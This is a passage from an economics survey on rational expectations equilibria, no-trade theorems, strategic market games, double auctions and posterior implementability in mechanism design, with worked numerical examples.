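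The trade may depend on signals, but the first premise covers only contracts on payoff-relevant events. So the proof replaces the goods each trader would receive or give up in each such event with their average over the signals. This removes a gamble, which leaves traders who dislike risk no worse off. Because their beliefs are concordant, they all calculate the averages with the same probabilities, so the trades still add up to zero. The initial allocation was therefore not efficient, which contradicts the first premise.

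Prices can still change when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey find an equilibrium after the news in which the price of a claim to a dollar in each state is its old price multiplied by the probability of the signals given that state. Suppose the claims for states 1 and 2 cost the same before the news. If the first now costs three times as much as the second, the signals were three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Traders can infer this without knowing one another's tastes or endowments, which partly answers the objection that an REE requires omniscient traders. But since nobody has a reason to trade at the new prices, the theorem doesn't explain how prices come to reflect the news.

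### What is left of speculation

*On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) considers a market in which the traders' gains add up to zero, everyone starts with the same beliefs, and nobody can use the asset for insurance. Trader *i* doesn't have to trade, so if he is risk-averse or risk-neutral, his expected gain E[*Gᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *P*] is at least zero for every signal *sᵢ* possible at price *P*. Averaging over these signals gives E[*Gᵢ* | *P*] ≥ 0. These averages add up to zero across traders, so each of them must be zero. Since E[*Gᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *P*] is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero for every signal, so no trader expects a gain, whatever his signal.

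Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who offers to bet that his proposition is true. Audience members with no information won't bet against somebody who has worked on it, but those with a counterexample will. The speaker should see that only people with a counterexample would accept the bet, so he withdraws the offer.

Investors might also buy a share because they hope to resell it for more than its dividends are worth. Tirole shows that such a bubble can last if traders look only one period ahead. If they plan over the whole future, it can't last, because each must sell out at some point to profit from it, and a finite number of traders can't all do so.

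Real markets have plenty of trade, so at least one premise must fail. The main explanations give up different ones:

| Why people trade | What the explanation gives up |
|---|---|
| They have risks or cash needs that earlier markets didn't cover | An efficient initial allocation |
| They read the same news differently | Concordant beliefs |
| They enjoy gambling | Traders who don't like risk |
| They don't ask why the other side accepts | Common knowledge that the trade is acceptable |
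| Some orders don't depend on the price (noise) | The assumption that everybody trades only when he expects to benefit |
| A new owner would use the asset differently | Payoffs that don't depend on who learns what |

Noise can belong in the first row instead. Tirole warns against calling noise traders irrational before describing the model more fully, since they may be hedging a risk that it leaves out. It also matters what traders disagree about. In Milgrom and Stokey's setting, traders have already bet on their different opinions about the chance of a drought, so a forecast produces no new trade unless they disagree about how reliable it is. In Tirole's market, traders have not bet beforehand, so any difference in prior beliefs can lead to trade.

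In *Information-based trade*, Bond and Eraslan (2006) doubt that insurance alone explains the volume of trade, because traders' needs for it would have to change very quickly. They propose the explanation in the last row. An asset is worth 2 if state α holds and its owner takes action A, 1 if state β holds and he takes action B, and nothing otherwise. The states are equally likely, and buyer and seller each have a signal that is right with probability 0.75. The buyer offers 0.8. The seller accepts only if his signal points to β, because he would then expect 0.75 from keeping the asset.

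The buyer learns the seller's signal from the acceptance. If his own signal points to α, the states are equally likely, so he takes action A and expects 1. If it also points to β, he takes action B and expects 0.9. Both traders gain even after inferring correctly from the trade, because the buyer uses both signals to make a better decision. This fits the sale of a controlling stake in a firm, Bond and Eraslan's leading example. It is less obviously relevant to somebody who buys a hundred shares, although they argue that better information can also improve the choice of a portfolio.

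### Revelation and insurance

If markets are otherwise complete and competitive, a fully revealing REE is efficient given the information it reveals, because once everybody knows the joint signal, no further trade could benefit one trader without harming another. But traders may lose, like Muendler's investors, if the news arrives before they have shared their risks. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, observed that risk-averse people would pay somebody who knew the future *not* to announce it before trading.

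In one example, two farmers have logarithmic utility, and rain and drought are equally likely. Farmer A harvests 150 tons if it rains and 50 in a drought, while farmer B harvests 50 tons if it rains and 150 in a drought. If they trade before they know anything about the weather, A promises B 50 tons if it rains, and B promises A 50 tons if there is a drought. Each then has 100 tons in either case.

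Suppose that A sees a forecast before he and B trade, and that it is right with probability *q*. The total harvest is 200 tons, rain or drought, so the prices of claims to a ton in rain and in drought are proportional to the probabilities of rain and drought, and therefore reveal the forecast. After a forecast of rain, A's harvest is worth 150*q* + 50(1 − *q*) tons, and he trades so as to have that amount in either weather. After a forecast of drought, he has 200 tons less that amount. The last column of the table shows the certain number of tons that would be as good for A as facing these two possibilities before the forecast. The numbers for B are the same with the forecasts reversed.

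| Accuracy of the forecast | A's tons after a forecast of rain | A's tons after a forecast of drought | Equivalent for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 110 | 90 | 99.5 |
| 75% | 125 | 75 | 96.8 |
| 90% | 140 | 60 | 91.7 |
| 100% | 150 | 50 | 86.6 |

The allocation in each row is efficient given the forecast, but both farmers are worse off than in the row above. They can insure each other only against the forecast being wrong, not against what it predicts, so a perfect forecast leaves them with no insurance. Both farmers lose the same amount, even though only one of them sees the forecast.

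This loss depends on the timing. If the farmers trade first and the forecast comes later, each keeps his 100 tons and, by Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, they don't trade again. Hirshleifer thought this order more reasonable, since people trade and produce information continuously. But this order still requires a market to have been open before anybody learned anything. Hirshleifer noted that information may be worth having if it improves production. In the farmers' case, a perfect forecast would have to help them raise both harvests by 15.5 percent to make up for the lost insurance.

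Hirshleifer thought that private foreknowledge would be very profitable even where it is useless to society. In his main example, everyone is identical and owns claims to 200 units of corn in one future state and 80 in another. A person who secretly learns that the first state will occur can sell his 80 claims on the second, which he knows are worthless, and buy 133 more on the first. If everybody learned it, prices would change but nobody would gain. Milgrom and Stokey reply that with rational expectations the informed person couldn't find a buyer at the old price, so he wouldn't gain either. Since everyone already holds what he wants, an offer to sell 80 claims suggests that the seller knows something.

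An REE may therefore be efficient and still be a poor arrangement, but judging it requires a fair comparison. A planner who knew every signal could easily do better, but he would have to get the traders to report their signals. *On the Welfare Analysis of Rational Expectations Equilibria with Asymmetric Information* (Laffont, 1985) so treats these equilibria as incentive compatible mechanisms and compares them with other mechanisms that face the same incentive and communication constraints.

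The example of the farmers shows why such constraints matter. Suppose that, whatever the forecast, A gives B 50 tons if it rains and B gives A 50 tons if there is a drought. Each farmer ends up with 100 tons, and neither can lie because the rule doesn't ask for reports. Before the forecast, both farmers prefer this rule to the REE. If the forecast is right 60 percent of the time, A accepts the swap even after seeing a forecast of rain, because keeping his own harvest would be worth only 96.7 tons to him. At 90 percent accuracy, keeping it would be worth 134 tons, so he refuses. Once accuracy exceeds about 63 percent, the swap works only if A commits to it before he sees the forecast.

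Gottardi and Rahi (2001), in *Efficiency properties of rational expectations equilibria with asymmetric information*, study the problem more generally and identify two forms of inefficiency. Another version of the paper concerns incomplete markets, in which traders can't insure every risk. If an REE reveals any information, a planner can generically make traders better off, even given what they know in equilibrium. The planner needs no extra assets and doesn't have to hide information, since he can change prices without changing what they reveal.

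Hiding information isn't always the right remedy either. In *Allocative and Productive Efficiency in REE with Asymmetric Information*, Messner and Vives (2001) examine a market in which producers have private information about costs. They find that prices contain too much information when their main role is to indicate scarcity, and too little when it is to inform.

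## Which trading rules could produce these prices?

Whether an REE is a good arrangement matters only if some market could produce one. The definition of an REE contains no trading rules. In *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982) consider this a serious omission, because Hayek's original question was how scattered information gets into prices.

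Any trading rules have to deal with the timing problem that traders learn from a price their own orders determine. Jackson and Peck (1994), in *Costly Information Acquisition, Price Volatility, and Efficiency in Competitive Market Games*, add that the price should depend only on the orders, which the usual definition of equilibrium doesn't require. Grossman's fully revealing price doesn't meet this requirement, because it varies with traders' signals even though their orders don't.

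The rules also have to address Hellwig's objection that traders who learn from the price ignore their own effect on it. In Grossman's market with four traders, the price rises by 0.2 when one trader's signal is 1 higher, yet each trader takes the price as given, which Hellwig called "schizophrenia". In a market without private information, a trader who buys little can safely ignore his effect on the price, but an informed trader may not be able to, because others react to what his order reveals as well as to its size.

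### Orders for every possible price

The usual answer to the timing problem is to have each trader submit a schedule with a quantity for every price, but this doesn't guarantee an REE. Dubey and colleagues cite Beja's result that games with such schedules have equilibria that are not REE.

Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, keeps the schedules but lets traders know their effect on the price. Suppose each extra unit a trader buys raises the price by *λ*. If he is buying *X* units, one more costs him *P* plus *λX*, because he also pays more for the others. With constant risk aversion, his demand becomes

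*X* = ( E[*u* | *I*] − *P* ) / ( *r* · Var[*u* | *I*] + *λ* ).

The trader from the first section expects a return of 10 with variance 4, has risk aversion 0.05 and buys 5 units at a price of 9. If *λ* is 0.2, he buys only 2.5 units at that price.

Kyle's market also has noise traders, whose orders are random. When informed traders cut back their orders, the noise stays the same, so the price reveals less than it would if they took prices as given. *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information* (2024) compares an insider who foresees that her orders will move the price with one who takes the price as given, even though her orders move it too. Laffont and Maskin (1990), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market*, find that a large trader typically prefers a price that reveals none of his information, provided the asset's return isn't too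 variable.

Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, replace the noise traders with Diamond and Verrecchia's random initial holdings, so everyone is rational and some of the trading is for insurance. Traders who know their price impact cut back on speculation and insurance in the same proportion. They trade less than they would if they ignored that impact, but the price reveals just as much.

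Let *q* again be the precision of each signal, *V* the variance of initial holdings and *T* the number of traders. The price passes on a fraction *φ* = *q*/(*q* + *V*) of the precision of each other trader's signal. If signals and holdings are independent across traders and the signals concern the whole payoff, solving the model shows that each trader makes only a fraction

(1 − 2*φ* − 1/(*T* − 1)) / (1 − *φ*)

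of the trade he would want at the resulting price if he couldn't affect it. If this number isn't positive, no equilibrium in linear schedules exists. The table shows it for *q* = 1.

| Variance of initial holdings | Fraction of precision passed on | 4 traders | 10 traders | Very many traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 61% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 40% | no equilibrium | 15% | 33% |
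| 1 or less | 50% or more | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

Adding traders doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes the price more informative. Each unit traded then moves the price less, but the asset is less risky, so traders want to buy or sell much larger amounts. Their total effect on the price is therefore still significant.

The last row includes the nearly noiseless markets whose limit is Grossman's fully revealing price. Diamond and Verrecchia found equilibria there by assuming that traders take the price as given. Those equilibria don't exist when traders know their price impact. Lee and Kyle restore an equilibrium by adding noise traders and letting the noise traders' orders shrink to zero. In the limit nobody trades, and each trader's schedule moves the price halfway to what he thinks the asset is worth.

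If part of the payoff is unknown to everybody, some risk always remains. A market with very many independent signals then becomes competitive, but the price reveals almost none of the available information. Lee and Kyle conclude that a market can't be both perfectly competitive and fully informative, even with infinitely many traders.

### Bids before prices

Dubey and colleagues object that nobody could do the calculations that complete schedules require. They also think much real trade doesn't depend on the price, as when a farmer brings his wheat to market whatever it sells for. So in their 1987 game, traders act only on their own signals. All of a good goes up for sale, and buyers bid amounts of money. The price is the total bid divided by the quantity for sale, and each buyer receives his bid divided by the price. After everybody has seen the first round's prices, a second round follows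 with new goods.

To apply this rule to the two economies from the earlier sections, suppose there are very many traders of each type, all with enough *y* to pay for their bids, and the state is the same in both rounds. A bid of *b* buys *b*/*p* units of *x* and costs *b* units of *y*. A trader therefore maximises *a*·log(*b*) − *b*, and his best bid is *a*, or the average value of *a* if he doesn't know the state.

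| Economy and state | Informed and uninformed bids, round 1 | Price, round 1 | Informed and uninformed bids, round 2 | Price, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned tastes, state 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.833 | 1 and 1 | 0.667 |
| Aligned tastes, state 2 | 2 and 1.5 | 1.167 | 2 and 2 | 1.333 |
| Kreps, state 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.833 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Kreps, state 2 | 2 and 1.5 | 1.167 | 2 and 1 | 1 |

The first round has the unsophisticated prices and the second has the full communication prices. The exact match in the first round depends on these tastes, which make a trader spend the same amount on *x* whatever its price. Trading in two rounds also works in Kreps's economy, which has no REE. The price in round 2 is 1 in both states, but the uninformed traders remember the price from round 1.

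Information also keeps some of its value, because prices take a round to reveal it. With aligned tastes, an informed trader's first-round gain over not trading is equivalent to 0.027 units of *y* in state 1 and 0.017 in state 2. Dubey and colleagues prove more generally that with a continuum of traders, for almost all tastes and endowments, equilibria exist, prices reveal the state after the first round, and better-informed traders do better.

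With a finite number of traders, Dubey and colleagues find equilibria in which some traders don't reveal their information in the first round. Small changes in tastes or endowments don't remove these equilibria, which rely on threats about the second round. Such threats are impossible with a continuum of traders because nobody would notice one trader's deviation. If traders can buy and sell information, there may be no equilibrium.

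The result would look like an REE if everybody waited for the second round, but they may not, even when the rounds are very close together. Dubey and colleagues give an example in which people trade in both rounds because the prices differ.

Jackson and Peck show how far a single round can be from an REE even when no trader can affect the price. Infinitely many risk-neutral traders, each with his own signal, decide how much of an asset to offer and how much money to bid for it. Suppose the asset pays 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. A trader's signal is either high or low, and the chance that it is high is 20, 50 or 80 percent respectively. In the fully revealing REE, the price equals the payoff. In the market game, the only equilibrium prices with trade are these:

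| Payoff | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.391 |
| 1 | 1.109 |

Anyone who sees the price can tell what the asset will pay, but by then the bids are in. Buyers pay more than the asset is worth in two cases and less in the other, and a buyer with a high signal breaks even on average. The price has a variance of 0.137, compared with 0.125 for the payoff. Jackson and Peck find that the price always equals the payoff for some combinations of payoffs and signals, but that this is impossible for many others.

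### Double auctions with many traders

Some auction models come closer to an REE. Paul Milgrom (1981) and Pesendorfer and Swinkels (1997) model informed buyers who bid strategically, but the sellers only supply a fixed number of units. Reny and Perry (2006), in *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, compare these passive sellers to noise traders because the market would collapse without them. In their own model, all buyers and sellers are informed and strategic.

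Each seller owns one unit, each buyer wants one, and nobody wants a second. Buyers bid the highest price they would pay, and sellers bid the lowest they would accept. If there are *m* units, the auctioneer picks a price between the *m*th and (*m* + 1)th highest of all bids. Everyone who bid more than this price ends up with a unit, and those who bid less do not.

The main example has a continuum of traders, half of them sellers. Nobody observes the good's quality *ω*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each trader's signal *s* is a random number between 0 and *ω*, and a unit is worth *s* + *ω* to him. If a price reveals *ω*, the traders with the higher signals want the units. There are enough units for half the traders, so the trader with the median signal, *ω*/2, must be indifferent. The fully revealing REE price is therefore *ω*/2 + *ω* = 1.5*ω*.

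Suppose everybody in the auction bids three times his signal. The price is then the median bid, 3 × *ω*/2, which is the REE price. A trader gets a unit if 3*s* > 1.5*ω*, or equivalently, if *s* + *ω* > 1.5*ω*. So he gets a unit exactly when it is worth more to him than it costs, and he couldn't have done better even if he had known *ω*.

For instance, if *ω* is 0.6, the price is 0.9. A trader with a signal of 0.4 bids 1.2, although a unit is worth only 1.0 to him. His bid makes sense because if the price had been 1.2, *ω* would have been 0.8 and the unit would have been worth 1.2 to him. Each trader bids what a unit would be worth to him if the price equaled his bid. He has to bid before he sees the price, but since he wants only one unit, his bid works as a complete demand schedule.

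With finitely many traders, a single trader's bid can affect the price, so buyers bid a little less, sellers ask a little more, and some worthwhile trades don't happen. Reny and Perry prove that these distortions become negligible in a large market. If there are enough traders and bids are restricted to a fine enough grid of prices, the auction generically has an equilibrium arbitrarily close to the fully revealing REE.

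The steps between allowed bids have to be small because otherwise ties can make a trader with a higher signal bid less. Suppose the only relevant bids are 1 and 2, a unit is worth about 1.5 to a buyer, and the auctioneer draws lots among those who bid exactly the price. With a low signal, the buyer expects a price of 1, so he bids 2 to be sure of getting a unit. With a slightly higher signal, he expects a price of 2, so he bids 1 to avoid overpaying. If the steps are small, neighbouring prices are almost equally likely and this effect is too weak to matter.

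The theorem proves that a good equilibrium exists, but the auction always has a bad one too, in which buyers bid zero, sellers ask for more than the item could be worth, and nobody trades. The theorem also requires risk-neutral traders with the same tastes, who receive signals of the same kind and want one unit each. Barelli and Govindan (2024), in *Existence of monotone equilibria in large double auctions*, shorten the proof and remove two technical assumptions, but they still assume symmetry. They note that without it, large auctions may be unable to produce allocations close to the REE.

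Adding a trader to the example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a unit is worth 2*ω* − 0.2 to him. This is more than the REE price of 1.5*ω* only if *ω* is above 0.4, so he wants to buy only when the price is above 0.6. He can't express this with a bid in the auction, because a bid of 1 also buys at 0.5, but he could with a full demand schedule.

Reny and Perry also require a trader's own signal to affect what the good is worth to him, if only slightly. Unlike Grossman's traders, he then has a reason to use his signal even when the price reveals *ω*. This dependence can also preserve the incentive to collect information. In *A Large-Market Rational Expectations Equilibrium Model*, traders still have a reason to acquire signals even though there are no noise traders and the equilibrium is efficient.

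### Instructions that nobody wants to change

*Self-fulfilling mechanisms and rational expectations* (Forges and Minelli, 1997) starts from the game with bids and adds a mechanism that gives each trader instructions. The traders' actions produce a public signal, which in a market is the price. The mechanism is *self-fulfilling* if no trader would gain by changing his action once he knows what this signal reveals.

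With aligned tastes, for example, the mechanism could tell everybody to bid 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, which would give prices of 0.667 and 1.333. An uninformed trader who sees 0.667 infers that the state is 1, and 1 is then his best bid. Without instructions he would have bid 1.5 in both states, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Forges and Minelli prove that in their market game, self-fulfilling mechanisms lead to exactly the REE allocations. Bochet (2003), in *Switching from Complete to Incomplete Information*, notes that the result assumes a continuum of traders of finitely many types. Forges and Minelli (2014) also published a two-page corrigendum, which is relevant to the exact conditions.

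The equivalence can hold only if a trader learns nothing from his instruction that he couldn't learn from his own signal and the price. Otherwise, in Kreps's economy, the mechanism could instruct uninformed traders to bid 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The price would be 1 in both states, but the instruction would reveal the state, and every trader would be willing to follow his instruction. The economy would then have a self-fulfilling mechanism but no REE.

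This is an exact translation of the REE into game theory, but it doesn't really explain how prices form, because somebody still has to collect the information and work out the instructions. Forges and Minelli's other interpretation needs no such person. It relates self-fulfilling mechanisms to the same game repeated forever, where the outcomes are resting points that nobody wants to leave after seeing the prices. It leaves open whether the traders would reach those points.

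### A game in which somebody always lies

Glycopantis and colleagues turn their two-trader example, in which trader 2 gains by hiding part of what he owns, into a full game. The game has three equally likely states, and each trader sees only his own goods.

| State | Trader 1 owns | Trader 2 owns |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 and 1 | 1 and 10 |
| b | 7 and 1 | 1 and 7 |
| c | 4 and 1 | 1 and 7 |

Both traders announce what they own, then make the REE trade for the state that fits both announcements. If no state fits, they don't trade. Glycopantis and colleagues look for *perfect Bayesian equilibria*. In these equilibria, every announcement is optimal given the trader's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other trader's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever possible. The table shows each trader's utility, summed over the three states.

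| Outcome | Trader 1 | Trader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 7.30 | 8.46 |
| REE | 11.46 | 12.25 |
| Trader 2 always claims to have 7 of the second good | 10.93 | 12.69 |
| Trader 1 claims to have 4 of the first good whenever trader 2 claims to have 7 of the second | 11.89 | 11.65 |
| Both sometimes lie, at random | 11.25 | 12.10 |

If the traders announce at the same time, or trader 1 goes first, the only equilibrium is the one in which trader 2 always claims to have 7. If trader 2 goes first, all three equilibria with lies are possible. None of them is the REE, though both traders still do much better than without trade.

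Other trading rules would also fail to produce the REE trades unless they let somebody inspect trader 2's stock. Trader 1 can't tell state a from state b, so under any rules he behaves the same way in both. If some rules did lead to the REE trades, trader 2 could act in state a as he would in state b, make the trade meant for state b and keep his three extra units.

Glycopantis and colleagues prefer the *private core*, a set of contracts that depend only on each trader's own information and that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. These contracts exist under standard conditions and give nobody a reason to lie. But in Kreps's economy the private core includes not trading at all, so its outcomes can leave large gains from trade unrealized.

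### When three people know the answer

Chakravorti (1988), in *Information, Incentives and Rational Expectations*, proves that some trading rules lead to exactly the fully revealing REE if more than two traders know the state. Under earlier designs, traders had to report everything they knew, which could include their complete tastes. In Chakravorti's mechanism, each trader announces only a bundle of goods, a list of prices and one extra number.

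The designer picks three of the informed traders and posts the prices that at least two of them agree on, so none of the three can change the prices by lying on his own. A trader who asks for a different bundle gets it only if he can afford it at the posted prices. He faces the same choice as a trader in an REE, so he chooses the same bundle. Chakravorti also requires that traders still be content with the messages they sent once they see the outcome, a condition he takes from Green and Laffont.

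Chakravorti mentions used cars and skilled labour as markets in which several sellers are informed. These examples are convincing if all the sellers know the same fact, but not if each knows only the quality of his own car. He also cites a result by Blume and Easley that such rules can exist only if information is nonexclusive. Glycopantis's example doesn't meet this condition, since trader 1 can't always tell whether trader 2 has 7 units or 10.

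Bochet designs a similar mechanism and finds that in some economies it misses REE allocations. It produces exactly the REE allocations only if the rules force each trader to hold the same bundle whenever his signal and the price are the same. This restriction is part of the definition of an REE and is the reason Kreps's economy has none, but strategic behaviour alone doesn't produce it.

### Numbers, information and timing

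The negative example and the positive theorems are compatible. If Glycopantis's economy had a thousand copies of each trader, with all copies of trader 2 owning the same goods, a single copy of trader 2 couldn't hide the state by lying and would have little reason to depart from the REE trade. The number of traders matters less than whether their information is nonexclusive. When each trader has his own signal, a large market helps only if each is also informationally small.

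Having many traders is not enough to reach the REE if they must bid before they can learn from the price. This is why Jackson and Peck's traders don't reach it, even though none of them can affect the price. Reny and Perry's traders also bid first, but each can express everything they would want to do after seeing the price with a single number. This works in the special case where each trader wants one unit, and only when the price is low enough.

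The strongest results therefore cover goods that are worth different amounts to different people. Economists mostly use the REE for financial assets, which pay the same to everyone who holds them. Reny and Perry exclude this case, partly because their risk-neutral traders would have no reason to trade such an asset. Lee and Kyle's traders trade such assets for insurance. In their model, the price in a competitive market can't reveal everything, however many people take part.

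## What changes when a designer chooses what to reveal?

Market clearing determines how much an REE price reveals. A mechanism designer has some control over what is revealed, because he can let people answer only yes or no, keep their bids secret or publish a summary. But in both settings people learn from whatever becomes public, so we have to check whether they would still act the same way once they know it.

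Suppose two partners are considering a joint venture. Each has a signal, a number drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The venture is worth to each partner their own signal plus half the other's, minus 0.875. It goes ahead only if both vote yes.

A partner's vote matters only if the other says yes. If the other says yes whenever his signal is above 0.5, a yes means that his signal is 0.75 on average. To a partner with signal *x*, the venture is then worth *x* + 0.375 − 0.875 = *x* − 0.5, so he should also say yes when his signal is above 0.5. It is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium for both partners to use this cutoff.

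It also holds if the partners can see each other's votes and change their own. A partner who sees a yes has already taken it into account, and one who sees a no can't start the venture alone.

The partners could instead report their exact signals, with the venture going ahead if both reports are above 0.5. Honest reports would lead to the same decisions as the votes, but the partners would learn more:

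| Partner 1's signal | Partner 2's signal | Decision | Value to partner 1, knowing only that partner 2 is above 0.5 | Value to partner 1, knowing partner 2's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.00 | Don't go ahead | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | Go ahead | 0.10 | −0.015 |

With a signal of 0.45, partner 1 now wishes he had reported more than 0.5. With 0.60, he wishes he had reported less.

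### Posterior implementability

Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, study such situations in general. They have in mind parties who negotiate without commitment and then sign a contract. When the parties sign, they know everything the negotiations revealed, and they must still want the contract.

Let *g*(*m₁*, *m₂*) be the probability that the venture goes ahead after messages *m₁* and *m₂*, and let *v₁*(*x*, *y*) be its value to player 1 when the signals are *x* and *y*. A decision rule is posterior implementable if some mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium that produces it, and if in that equilibrium player 1's message *m₁* always maximises

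*g*(*m*, *m₂*) · E[ *v₁*(*x*, *y*) | *x*, *m₂* ]

over all messages *m* he could have sent. The same must hold for player 2. In an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium, a message only has to be best on average over the other player's possible messages. Here it has to be best against each one.

Economists usually simplify such problems with the revelation principle. If a mechanism produces some rule in a Bayesian equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same rule by asking people for their private information and making honest answers optimal. The principle fails for posterior implementability because honest answers disclose too much, as they did in the venture. Green and Laffont show that honest reports of exact signals can work only if the decision never varies or each player wants the same decision whatever the signals are.

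If the designer allows fewer possible messages, players learn less from one another and have less reason to change their minds, but the decision can't reflect what they know as closely.

### Why the decision takes only two values

Green and Laffont's main theorem covers two players and two decisions (going ahead or not), with no payments. It assumes that a higher signal is good news for both players, that a high signal for one doesn't make a low signal for the other more likely, and that both players are indifferent at only finitely many pairs of signals. The probability of going ahead then takes at most two values, except on a negligible set of signals. When the two players' signals are plotted against each other, a descending step function separates the region with the lower probability from the region with the higher one.

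The proof is long, but the main ideas are fairly simple:

- Once player 1 has seen the other's message, he expects either a gain or a loss from the venture. If he expects a gain, he wants the highest probability he can get, and if he expects a loss, the lowest. He accepts something in between only at the single signal where he expects exactly zero.
- The venture is worth more to him when his own signal is higher, so the signals at which he sends a given message form an interval.
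- A higher message from player 2 is good news, so it lowers the signal above which player 1 wants to go ahead. This threshold moves in jumps, one for each message, which produces the steps.
- A smooth boundary would require messages that reveal exact signals. Both players would then have to be indifferent everywhere along it, which the assumptions rule out.

If a vertical step is at player 1's signal *t* and covers player 2's signals from *a* to *b*, it must satisfy

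E[ *v₁*(*t*, *y*) | *x* = *t*, *a* < *y* < *b* ] = 0.

Horizontal steps satisfy the same condition for player 2. In the yes-or-no vote, the vertical step is at 0.5 and covers signals from 0.5 to 1. It satisfies the condition because 0.5 + 0.375 − 0.875 = 0.

Solving these equations for the venture gives several other rules that survive disclosure. The table compares the partners' expected gains.

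| Rule | Partner 1's gain | Partner 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead if both say yes (each does above 0.5) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Go ahead if either says yes (each does above 0.7) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Partner 1 says no below 0.482 and yes above 0.732, and otherwise lets partner 2 decide, who says yes above 0.571 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Each gives a score of 1, 2 or 3, with cutoffs at 0.474 and 0.605, and they go ahead if the total is at least 5 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
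| Best joint decision if both signals were known | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Green and Laffont suggest, without proving it, that more messages make an efficient decision more likely. In this example, giving both partners a third message raises their total gain slightly, but giving it only to partner 1 lowers the total. The partners can't achieve the best joint decision even if messages stay secret, because a partner with a high signal would exaggerate it.

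Even if two rules each survive disclosure, a lottery between them may not. Suppose a coin toss after the vote determines whether both partners must agree or partner 1 decides alone. If the votes are secret, partner 1 votes yes when his signal is above 0.584, and partner 2 votes yes when the signal is above 0.479. But if partner 1 has a signal of 0.55, votes no and then sees that partner 2 voted yes, he wants to change his vote. Green and Laffont find the same problem in an example of their own.

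### Publishing bids but not signals

A stricter requirement is ex post implementation, under which each player's strategy must remain optimal after he learns everybody's exact signals. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that when each signal consists of several numbers and people care about one another's signals, generically only rules that always choose the same alternative meet this requirement, even if people can make payments. The result does not cover rules that randomise.

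In a short companion note, *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) explain that what posterior implementation requires depends on what the mechanism discloses. It requires only Bayesian equilibrium if the mechanism discloses nothing, and ex post implementation if the mechanism discloses all signals. If the mechanism discloses only some information about the signals, posterior implementation may be possible even when ex post implementation is not.

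In one example, two people bid for an object in a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each bidder has two signals, *p* and *c*, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each values the object at his own *p* plus the product of both bidders' *c*'s. A bid is a single number, so it can't reveal both signals.

Suppose a bidder with *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5 loses to a bid of 0.8. Bidders who bid 0.8 have an average *c* of about 0.5, so he values the object at about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and is content to have lost. But the bid of 0.8 could have come from a rival with *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 1. If he learned that, he would value the object at 1 and regret not bidding more. The equilibrium therefore holds if the designer publishes the bids, but not if the designer publishes the signals.

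The example assumes that the seller must sell. Jehiel and colleagues credit Sushil Bikhchandani with observing that ex post implementation is possible if the seller can keep the object. Having only two bidders also helps. Green and Laffont mention Paul Milgrom's point that in a second-price auction, nobody wants to change his bid after learning the second-highest bid, but some bidders generally would if they saw all the bids.

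### A show of hands

In *Posterior implementability in an n-person decision problem*, Niemeyer (2022) extends Green and Laffont's analysis to any number of players. He finds that score voting can produce every posterior implementable rule. Each player submits a whole number from a given range, and the decision depends on whether the total exceeds a quota. The partners' scores of 1, 2 and 3 are one example, and a yes-or-no vote is another.

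He also finds that what is possible depends crucially on the number of players. A version of the venture with three partners and majority voting shows why a third player makes things harder. Each partner values the venture at his own signal plus half of the next partner's and a quarter of the remaining partner's, minus 0.875, going in the order 1, 2, 3 and back to 1.

In a secret ballot, it is an equilibrium for each partner to vote yes above 0.5. Partner 1's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and he doesn't know which of them voted yes. In a show of hands he does know, and it matters to him because he gives more weight to partner 2's signal:

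| Partner 2's vote | Partner 3's vote | Partner 1 wants to go ahead if his signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.4375 |
| No | Yes | 0.5625 |

If partner 1's signal is 0.53, he votes yes but wants to switch after seeing partner 2 vote no and partner 3 vote yes. A unanimity rule avoids this problem because his vote then matters only when both others vote yes. The outcomes of many collective decision procedures are sensitive to details such as whether people vote by secret ballot or show of hands, according to *Axel Niemeyer*, a University of Bonn profile in which Niemeyer describes his thesis.

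Green and Laffont suggested studying what happens when players send their messages to a central agent and see only his decision. *Private Posterior Implementation in Collective Decision Problems* (Harasha, 2024) defines a version of their concept for this case. The three partners' secret ballot satisfies it. If partner 1 votes yes and learns only that the venture will go ahead, he knows that at least one of the others also voted yes, but he can't tell which, so he has no reason to change his vote.

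A price is also a public summary of many private orders. Harasha names price vectors as a further application, but the draft does not finish the general characterisation. The draft also includes the claim that the revelation principle fails here, which seems wrong because, if only the decision becomes public, people can tell the central agent their exact signals without revealing them to one another.

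### When messages leak

Messages that a designer means to keep secret may leak. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies mechanisms in which some players may see others' moves before choosing their own, as fast traders on financial markets and blockchains sometimes can. The designer doesn't control these leaks or know who sees what.

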